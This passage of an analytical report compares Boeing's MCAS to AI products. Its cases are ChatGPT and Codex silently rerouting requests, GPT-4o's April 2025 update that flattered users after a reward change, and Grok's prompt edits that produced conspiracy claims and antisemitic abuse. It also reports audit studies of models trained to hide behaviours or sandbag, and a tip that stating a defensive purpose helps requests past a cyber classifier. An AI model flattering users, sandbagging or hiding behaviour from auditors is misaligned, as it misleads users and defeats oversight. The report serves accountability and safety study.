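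MCAS also failed some of Boeing's own requirements, including that it not interfere with recovery from a dive and that it have no "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft.

### What pilots learned between the crashes

After Lion Air 610 crashed, Boeing issued a bulletin for the operations manual on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. These first notices gave pilots instructions but did not mention MCAS.

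The directive did describe the symptoms, including a nose-down force that grew as the stabilizer moved repeatedly. Pilots were to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure, move the cutout switches to "cutout" and leave them there for the rest of the flight. After airlines asked for more information, Boeing sent them a message on 10 November that named MCAS and explained how it worked. Even so, in January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manuals remained valid.

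The remedy was already public when Ethiopian 302 took off. The crew seem to have used the cutout switches, but these could not undo the nose-down trim that MCAS had already applied, and power to the trim motor apparently came back on before the final dive.

A crew that followed the directive exactly would have left the power off. But the notices changed only what pilots could know. The aircraft still acted on one sensor, repeated its commands and produced the same large number of alerts. Its safety depended on a quick and complete response from pilots as much as before, and perhaps more, because they now had to remember a new instruction during an emergency.

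### The redesign

Three changes to the software addressed this:

- MCAS compares the readings of both AoA sensors and no longer acts on one alone.
- It activates once for each high-AoA event, so it does not keep returning after the pilots have countered it.
- Its authority is limited, so it can no longer build up nose-down trim through repeated commands.

Boeing had already used safeguards like these in an earlier MCAS, which did a similar job on the KC-46 tanker it built for the US Air Force. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Its pilots could also switch it off just by pulling back on the control column, which MAX pilots could not do. The MAX version differed in how it handled a bad sensor reading and a pilot's attempt to override it.

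Boeing also reversed its position on the manuals. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of its commercial aircraft division, told Congress in October 2019 that the company now understood pilots wanted more information and that the manuals would include it.

Changing MCAS would not correct the method used to approve it, so the NTSB asked the FAA to address all large airliners. Wherever manufacturers had assumed that pilots would respond promptly to a failure, they would have to consider every alert the failure could set off. The NTSB also asked for better ways to test such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already called the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002.

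### The criminal case

The US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and in 2021 agreed to defer the prosecution if the company met certain conditions. ArcaMax reports that in 2024, soon after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The two sides negotiated a new deal that year, but Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, rejected it.

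The Justice Department and Boeing tried again with a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May 2025, and O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November (Justice Department, *United States v. Boeing Company*). Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and its own safety and quality measures (Fortune, 2025). The agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor believed he had no power to refuse, but wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

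Some of the families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled that the department had not violated their rights as crime victims. Their lawyer objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court declined to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction over the dismissal, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). The charge against Boeing has therefore ended without a trial.

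### Six features to look for in AI products

The six features of MCAS can be used to test other systems. Each is based on a documented fact about the aircraft, and the test doesn't require proof that anyone meant to deceive.

| Feature | The fact about MCAS | The question for an AI product or agent |
|---|---|---|
| It overrides or replaces a person's choice | MCAS kept moving the stabilizer nose-down while pilots pulled the column back | Did the system do something other than what the person chose? |
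| The person was not told | The FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual | Could the affected person have known that the system had this power? |
| Nothing cross-checks its input | MCAS used one AoA sensor, although the aircraft had two | Did the system act on one signal that it could have compared with another? |
| It resumes after being overridden | MCAS could issue a new command five seconds after a pilot trimmed against it | Did the system start again after someone stopped or corrected it? |
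| Its safety rests on an assumed human response | The "major" rating assumed that pilots would respond promptly | Does the company rely on someone noticing and stepping in, and has it tested whether people do? |
| No working indicator reaches the person | The alert for disagreeing AoA sensors did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft | Did anything show the affected person what was happening at the time? |

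The first two features together make up hidden automated authority. A system with only those two may do little damage, because people can still catch its mistakes. The other four determine whether a mistake gets through, and they can remain after a company has disclosed everything, as they did on Ethiopian 302. The six features don't determine how serious a mistake is, so a shopping assistant could have all of them and do no more harm than ordering the wrong groceries.

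## ChatGPT and Codex: requests moved to another model without notice

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers could choose a model from a menu, and some chose GPT-4o because they found the newer GPT-5 cold. That month, OpenAI began testing software that could override their choice. If a message seemed sensitive or emotional, the software sent it to another model without notifying the user.

### The safety router in ChatGPT

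OpenAI had described the idea in advance in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September. It said ChatGPT would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025) covered the plan the same day. Some people welcomed it, including Reece (2025), who called it a good change on his blog and regretted only that it had not come earlier.

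Later that month, users worked out that ChatGPT was switching their models. The Decoder reported that they had identified one called "gpt-5-chat-safety" behind some answers, and another that seemed to handle requests for something possibly illegal. One user's technical review found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to the safety model, as did questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness. These users were testing the product from outside, so their account of what triggered a switch is partly guesswork.

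Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) on 28 September that OpenAI was testing "a new safety routing system". The system could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive subjects. It routed each message separately, and any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

This did not satisfy many paying users. Nield writes in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off or easily see when it happened. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater".

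In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) presented evidence that newer models handled these conversations better. It mentions the rerouting in half a sentence and does not offer a label or an off switch. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, the model that many of the complaints were about, from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other older models. The retirement ended the argument over GPT-4o in ChatGPT without settling whether users should see which model had answered them.

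### Whether a blog post counts as notice

Anyone who read the post of 2 September knew that ChatGPT might override their choice of model, while the Lion Air pilots had no comparable warning about MCAS. But the post described a narrower system than the one users encountered. It mentioned acute distress, whereas Turley's phrase, "sensitive and emotional topics", could include a bad day at work. Boeing's 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines similarly described MCAS as it was before Boeing made it more powerful.

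The post also gave no starting date, so three weeks later even someone who had read it could not tell whether an odd answer came from the new system or from GPT-4o. A person in distress is particularly unlikely to be thinking of a company's blog post.

Turley compared the safety routing to the way ChatGPT already sent harder questions to a reasoning model. The comparison works for people who had let OpenAI choose the model, but it is much weaker for those who had picked GPT-4o, because the routing overrode their choice.

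Telling people "when asked" corresponds to step 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it helps only those who already suspect a switch. Because each message was routed separately, the model that answered the question might not be the one that wrote the reply the user doubted. Users also reported that questions about ChatGPT's persona triggered the router. If they were right, asking might itself have caused a switch.

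The post gave reasonable notice that OpenAI intended to move requests to another model in a crisis, but it did not adequately describe the broader system. Users also could not have learned from any general announcement which of their answers came from another model.

### Codex and the cybersecurity classifier

The day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning. In the afternoon, the responses became much slower and felt different, so the user turned on detailed logging. The log entry they posted in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had responded.

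Slowness alone would have been weak evidence that requests were being moved to another model. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether launch-day demand was the cause.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex a week earlier, on 5 February. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, meaning it might remove obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warned that classifiers would look for suspicious activity and that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". It did not mention that a different model could answer their requests.

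OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page of developer documentation, explains that when the classifiers detected high-risk activity, Codex sent the request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. At first, only the latest alpha, an early test version of the command-line program, displayed a message about the switch. OpenAI promised the same message in every other client "in the next few days". It had therefore turned on the rerouting before most people had software that could display the message.

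At that stage the checks also applied to whole accounts. A flagged developer could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which required individuals to verify their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

OpenAI acknowledged that it might "occasionally" flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but did not give the share of users affected. A commenter in a thread started by usefulposter claimed that a bug had caused the false flags and that OpenAI had apparently fixed it, but the OpenAI text quoted in support does not mention a bug.

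The share of traffic affected can understate the problem for users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and a developer sends 100 harmless requests in a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If checks apply to whole accounts, one false flag could then affect everything else the developer did. Anthropic was more specific about the hidden limits it briefly planned for Claude Fable 5. Velosa reports that the company estimated the share of organisations affected, under 0.1%, as well as the share of traffic.

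False flags were still occurring in April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide (Vaughan, 2026), lists login code, cookie handling and network protocols among the common causes. One user reported being flagged while tidying up the interface of their own program. An OpenAI collaborator thanked them and said the report would help tune the classifier.

OpenAI handled the same suspicion differently in its API. According to wording that a user copied into the forum thread in February, customers whose activity crossed a threshold could temporarily lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and their requests would return an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the same error for later models and an appeal process for customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends.

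An error is more disruptive than a weaker answer. It can stop a job halfway, and a business that does not identify its users individually may lose access for all of them. But its engineers know that something has happened and won't mistake an answer from GPT-5.2 for one from the model they requested. The Codex user got an answer that looked normal and had to go through a log to find out which model had written it.

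### When most flags are wrong

MCAS acted on the reading from one angle-of-attack vane. A router has no direct way to determine whether a user is suicidal or writing malware, so it acts on a classifier's output. If no independent source confirms that output before the router switches models, the router, like MCAS, is relying on an unchecked input.

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if risky ones are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests is risky, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the effect is general. Out of 100,000 requests:

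| | Risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

The router moves 1,094 flagged requests to another model. Only 95 of them, or about 9%, are risky, and the other 999 are harmless.

Even if the classifier caught all 100 risky requests, the share of flagged requests that are risky would still be about 9%. Reducing the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to nearly half.

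A second check would help more. If the router acted only when two equally accurate and independent checks agreed, it would move about 90 risky requests and 10 harmless ones, and it would miss about 10 risky requests instead of 5. In practice, two classifiers given the same text would make many of the same mistakes, so the second check would need to use other information, such as the account's history or the user's answer to a question. Earlier flags on the account wouldn't be independent evidence, because they came from the same classifier.

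OpenAI makes the same base-rate argument in a footnote to its October post, comparing the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the invented error rates above, fewer than 5% of flags for suicidal thinking would be correct, and fewer than 1% of those for psychosis or mania. The post does not give the real error rates. ChatGPT's router also covered a much wider range of subjects than these emergencies, so OpenAI may have wanted it to catch a message about an ordinary bereavement.

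If the only effect on a sad but safe user is a more careful answer, ten false alarms may be acceptable for the sake of helping one person in danger. False alarms are harder to accept in Codex, where they give a developer a less capable model for ordinary work. In both products, most of the people affected have done nothing that justifies hiding the switch from them.

### The case for switching, and for keeping quiet

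The case for moving a distressed person to a better model is fairly strong. For the October post, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from serious mental health conversations. The new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer answers that they judged undesirable than GPT-4o did, depending on the category. Someone in crisis may be unable to compare models, and could have chosen GPT-4o because it was more agreeable.

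The evidence comes from OpenAI, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. It also concerns an October update to GPT-5, made after the routing tests had begun. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, the updated model's behaviour was acceptable in 92% of cases by OpenAI's automated scoring, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. Some of the messages rerouted in September may have gone to a reasoning model or to the special version of GPT-5, and the post gives no separate results for that version. The figures are therefore better evidence for rerouting as a policy than for what ChatGPT was doing in September.

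None of this requires secrecy. A plain label could name the model without giving a reason. That would avoid most of the distress a vulnerable person might feel if a notice told them that software had judged them unstable.

Secrecy is easier to justify when the user may be an adversary. An attacker who sees every flag can use each one to test the classifier, rewording the request until it gets through. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding its limits on Fable 5. When it made the limits visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

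This argument applies much better to requests about malware than to messages about grief, because few people who write to ChatGPT about a death are trying to defeat a safety system. Yet OpenAI promised a notice on every switch in Codex, where attackers are a real concern, while ChatGPT users had to ask. The early Codex arrangement was also poor at hiding switches from attackers, because the responding model's name was in the logs. A determined attacker would probably look there, even though an ordinary developer would not.

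Telling users when the switch happens also helps improve the classifier, because OpenAI asks Codex users to report wrong flags with a feedback command, and people can't report a switch they haven't noticed. A developer who doesn't know about the switch may also blame the wrong model for bad code or waste time looking for a fault that isn't there. Vaughan advises developers to state their defensive purpose at the start of a request so that the classifier is less likely to flag it. If that works, it presumably also works for attackers who lie about their purpose. The people most likely to be flagged would then be honest users who don't know that wording matters.

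These reasons favor an immediate notice, except possibly for narrow safeguards against serious misuse. Even there, companies can deter repeated probing while still telling the customer about a refusal. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. OpenAI's API suspends access after enough suspicious activity.

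### How products announced a switch in 2026

By April, Codex had the notices it lacked in February. Vaughan describes a message that appears in the command-line program or the app when a switch occurs, and a record of the model change in the session files. He also quotes a banner that warns of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses. A developer who saw only that banner would know they had been flagged but might not realise that another model was answering.

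Anthropic's apps give more information. Besides the notice and the label on the answer, the model menu itself moves to the model that took over, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. In ChatGPT the complaint had been that the menu no longer meant anything. The replacement depends on the subject:

| Subject of the flagged request | What Claude Opus 5.5 does |
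|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Higher-risk biology | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Building frontier language models | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocks the request outright |

When a fallback model answers, the customer pays that model's rates. This addresses a complaint in the Codex threads, where one commenter called it stealing to charge for one model and use another. Users can also turn off automatic switching, which ChatGPT's users could not do.

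Anthropic discloses these switches, but its classifiers are still imprecise. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the model's safeguards "intentionally broad" and tells people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing* says that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. A user whose request is wrongly flagged still loses the better model, but knows it and can rephrase the request, complain or use another product.

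### Which of the six features were present

| Feature | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Codex, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It overrides or replaces a person's choice | Yes | Yes |
| The person was not told | Partly: an earlier post described a narrower system | Partly: the launch-day post on Trusted Access mentioned classifiers but not the switch |
| Nothing cross-checks its input | Probably: OpenAI described no second check | Probably: identity checks came after the flag |
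| It resumes after being overridden | Yes | Yes, by one user's account |
| Its safety rests on an assumed human response | Partly: users had to suspect a switch and ask | Partly: users had to notice a false flag and report it or verify their identity |
| No working indicator reaches the person | Yes, unless the person asked | Yes in most clients at first; OpenAI added notices later |

Both products therefore had most of the features to some degree, though far less was at stake than on an aircraft. The assumed human response matches least well, because Boeing relied on pilots to prevent a crash, while OpenAI relied on users mainly to correct its mistakes.

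Reassertion was clearest in ChatGPT. A user could choose GPT-4o again after a rerouted answer, but the router assessed each message separately and could reroute the next one too. In Codex, verifying one's identity was meant to keep the better model in place, although a later commenter in the Hacker News thread reported that the switch came back even after verification. ChatGPT users had no such option. To keep GPT-4o for a whole conversation, they had to avoid the subjects that triggered the router, which Turley had described only as "sensitive and emotional topics".

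## GPT-4o and Grok: behaviour that changed without announcement

Unlike the cases of ChatGPT's router and Codex, which moved requests to a different model, GPT-4o and Grok changed their behaviour under the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In May and July, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, answered users with conspiracy theories and antisemitic abuse after changes to its instructions.

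Users can't tell these cases apart, because in each one a familiar product gives a strange answer. The company may understand a change and not disclose it, or it may not know how the model it released will behave. Fuller notices would fix the first problem but do little about the second.

### How GPT-4o became more flattering

OpenAI explained the update twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted three days later, described the training.

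OpenAI adjusts its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

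Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight given to user approval | Frank answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If one change raises the weight to 30%, the frank answer still scores higher, and testing that change alone reveals no problem. If a second change has the same effect as raising the weight to 50%, training starts to reward flattery. This shift happens at about 43%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not give the real weights.

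### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who had the new version seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

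The user data was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges models in A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had just trained this model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to please people would therefore pass these tests because of that fault. The testers were the only check that picked up the problem, so their role was roughly that of the second angle-of-attack vane on the 737 MAX, except that OpenAI heard their disagreement and overruled it, while MCAS never read the second vane.

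The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that by the weekend people were complaining about gushing and inappropriate praise. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that one user wrote on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI also faces at least 13 lawsuits after reports linking long exchanges with GPT-4o to suicides and killings, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin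 corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. Those reports do not establish that the model caused the deaths, and they concern GPT-4o generally rather than the few days of this update.

### Has OpenAI announced its updates since?

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) has an entry for the April update, dated 25 April 2025, that mentions memory, problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI conceded that this was too little and promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations.

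OpenAI has often announced changes to how its models behave. In February 2026 it announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). In March it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe".

OpenAI also had lapses. Five weeks after the promise, it withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model because monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The version had been live for several days, but the release notes mention it only in the entry about its withdrawal.

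OpenAI took longer to record a change it made in January 2026. On 10 January it deliberately reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a problem at two of its settings. It also unknowingly reduced a third, "Extended", which people choose for hard questions. The release notes record both changes in an entry dated 4 February, 25 days later, when OpenAI corrected the mistake. Between those dates, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement and promised to be clear about what was changing and when, as Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports.

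The best evidence that OpenAI took the promise seriously is from 29 October 2026, when it made the model in free ChatGPT briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that OpenAI admitted in a technical addendum that day that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI had published nothing comparable in April 2025. It showed the error rates only in a chart, but stated that a health score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

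### Grok in May 2025: an unapproved instruction

A system prompt applies to every conversation, so an edit of a few lines can change answers for all users at once without retraining. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt for Grok on X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists several examples). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that when users objected, Grok apologised and went straight back to the subject.

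xAI said that the edit was "unauthorized", that it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had got round the company's review of prompt changes. The statement did not say what had happened to the people involved.

It was the second such explanation in about three months. In February Grok had briefly ignored sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

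If xAI's account of the May incident is accurate, whoever made the edit hid it from the company's reviewers as well as from users. Outsiders cannot check that account. Musk had himself promoted the "white genocide" claim, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that he ordered the edit.

The edit may also have had unintended effects. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" may have carried over from one subject to the other. However, the text of that instruction came from Grok, whose accounts of its own instructions were unreliable. Some users received replies that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, while CNBC received a reply that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea.

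xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that people could review "every prompt change", as Cheddar reports. It also promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

### Grok in July 2025: old instructions return

On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Three days later, at about 11 p.m., an update to other code reactivated retired instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the explanation in which xAI blamed three of these instructions. One described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, another directed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third directed it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

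Grok answers in public threads on X, so the instruction about tone made its behaviour depend on the earlier posts in a thread. In a thread that contained hate speech, Grok produced more. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI then apologised, removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

Anyone relying on the prompts xAI had published since May would have looked for the cause in the wrong place, as Willison did. Before xAI explained itself, he guessed that the problem was a published line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI later blamed the line about offending people, which had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating those prompts by hand, and Willison recommended that it automate the process.

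Even a complete set of prompts might not have fully explained Grok's behaviour. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a small prompt edit was the cause, since such an edit doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. According to Maginative (2025), Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. If he was right, the old instructions exposed a weakness already in the model.

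Two more problems appeared with Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. When users asked for its view on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion first. It also searched the web when users asked for its surname, and repeated the "MechaHitler" joke it found there. xAI said the model had looked for its maker's views because it had none of its own. The company changed the prompt and pointed users to the new wording on GitHub, so this time the public could read the correction.

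### Who knew what

| | MCAS, before the first crash | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Pilots did not know it existed | A brief note mentioned "subtle changes" | Knew nothing of the edit | Had heard only that Grok was better |
| Deploying business | Airlines knew little; Southwest had seen slides on a weaker version | None in between: OpenAI runs ChatGPT | None in between: xAI ran Grok on X | None in between |
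| Staff | Some engineers knew about the single sensor and the repeated commands | Testers had doubts but did not identify the fault | Whoever made the edit knew | Nobody had noticed the old instructions, by xAI's account |
| Management | Approved the stronger version; the chief project engineer said he did not know either of those facts | OpenAI knew of the testers' doubts; it did not say who decided | Had not approved the edit, by xAI's account | Had not intended the change, by xAI's account |

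One way to separate concealed behaviour from unknown behaviour is to ask what a completely honest notice could have included on the day of release. Boeing could have told pilots that MCAS existed, used one sensor and could activate repeatedly. Whoever made the May edit could have shown users the instruction. OpenAI could have disclosed the new reward signal and its testers' unease, but not the flattery, which it had not yet recognised. In July xAI could have announced only that it was updating some code.

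GPT-4o therefore belongs in both categories. OpenAI knew it had changed the training but did not say so clearly, and it did not know how the change had affected the model.

### Does ignorance make a developer less culpable?

GPT-4o's flattery arguably differs from MCAS in an important way. Engineers could read the rule that MCAS followed, but nobody had written a rule telling GPT-4o to flatter people. A company cannot warn customers about a problem it hasn't discovered, and failing to notice a danger is not dishonest in the way that hiding a known one is.

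But Boeing didn't know how pilots would respond to all the alerts from a bad sensor either, because it had never tested this. If ignorance alone excused OpenAI, it would also excuse much of what Boeing did. So it matters whether the company had a reason to look for the problem and how hard it would have been to find.

OpenAI had several reasons to check for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk, and its testers felt that something was slightly off. Shortly before the full rollback began, Altman also wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, so the April update may have worsened an existing fault. But these warnings were much vaguer than Boeing's, which included a simulator run in which a slow response proved catastrophic. On this evidence, OpenAI was careless but not deceptive.

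Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of concealing features that made ChatGPT flatter people to keep them, including minors, on the platform (Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*). If she proves this, some of the flattery will count as concealed rather than merely unforeseen.

xAI had less excuse by July. After February and May it knew that a change to Grok's instructions could reach every user without anyone approving it. The company's defence in February, that an employee had acted alone, was also an admission that one employee could do this. Members of Congress from both parties later asked xAI whether its tests had shown any sign of antisemitism before the May and July updates and, if so, why it had released them. Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) contains the questions.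 If there were such signs, xAI's position was much closer to Boeing's.

A broader objection is that a company is responsible for choosing to release a system whose behaviour it cannot predict, whether or not it knew about a particular fault. OpenAI concedes that its tests "won't catch everything". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" (NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)). A developer who edits a prompt is therefore partly guessing how the model will respond.

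The less a company can predict a change's effects, the more slowly it should expose people to the change. This version of the objection is more useful than the literal one, which would rule out every language model because no test covers every conversation. OpenAI went from a small trial to a full release in two days. It could undo the update within days, which no aircraft manufacturer could do, but limiting the harm this way does not justify the speed of the release. OpenAI has since said that it may offer some updates to volunteers first.

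### What an audit could have found

Developers can look for behaviour they don't know about, and researchers have measured how well this works by planting hidden behaviours in models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, for *AuditBench*. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, and further training made the model less likely to admit the behaviour. In each run, an AI agent questioned one model and submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

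| Audit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only, all models | 35.5% |
| Best additional tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings of a text for the audited model to continue.

The agent could reliably identify models that flattered users just by talking to the models. It identified models that deferred to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64 runs, and this behaviour is closer to the dangerous side of the GPT-4o update. When the agent could read summaries of other automated test conversations, it identified these models in 41 runs.

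The agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, which made its task easier than a real pre-release check. But OpenAI had not trained GPT-4o to hide its flattery, and the public noticed it within a weekend. Testers looking for flattery would probably have found it. This makes ignorance a weaker excuse for OpenAI, though it is little evidence of whether testers would find subtler faults.

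A developer may miss some behaviour even after looking hard for it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave human auditors five models, some of which other researchers had trained to underperform on tests. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right, which is worse than chance. The other researchers were trying to fool the auditors and had given harmless models odd habits, such as using double negatives. Five models are too few to establish a success rate, but a company that had made this much effort could fairly claim that it did not know about behaviour it had missed.

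### Which features GPT-4o and Grok shared with MCAS

| Feature | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overrides or replaces a person's choice | Partly: same model name, different behaviour | Yes: it answered a question nobody had asked | Partly: it could follow the thread's tone instead of answering responsibly |
| The person was not told | Partly: the note was vague | Yes | Yes |
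| Nothing cross-checks its input | Partly: testers disagreed with the user data and OpenAI overruled them | Yes: the edit bypassed review | Yes, apparently: Grok copied the tone of earlier posts |
| It resumes after being overridden | No | Yes: it apologised and returned to the subject | Not shown |
| Its safety rests on an assumed human response | Yes: OpenAI relied on users to rate bad answers down | Partly: review depended on staff submitting their changes | Not shown |
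| No working indicator reaches the person | Yes | Yes: Grok's own explanations conflicted | Yes: the published prompts omitted the lines that xAI blamed |

The assumption about how users would respond to GPT-4o is the closest match to Boeing's reasoning about pilots. OpenAI expected users to press thumbs-down on bad answers, but many people enjoy being told they are right, so some of the model's ratings could improve as the fault got worse.

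## Can customers detect that a model has changed?

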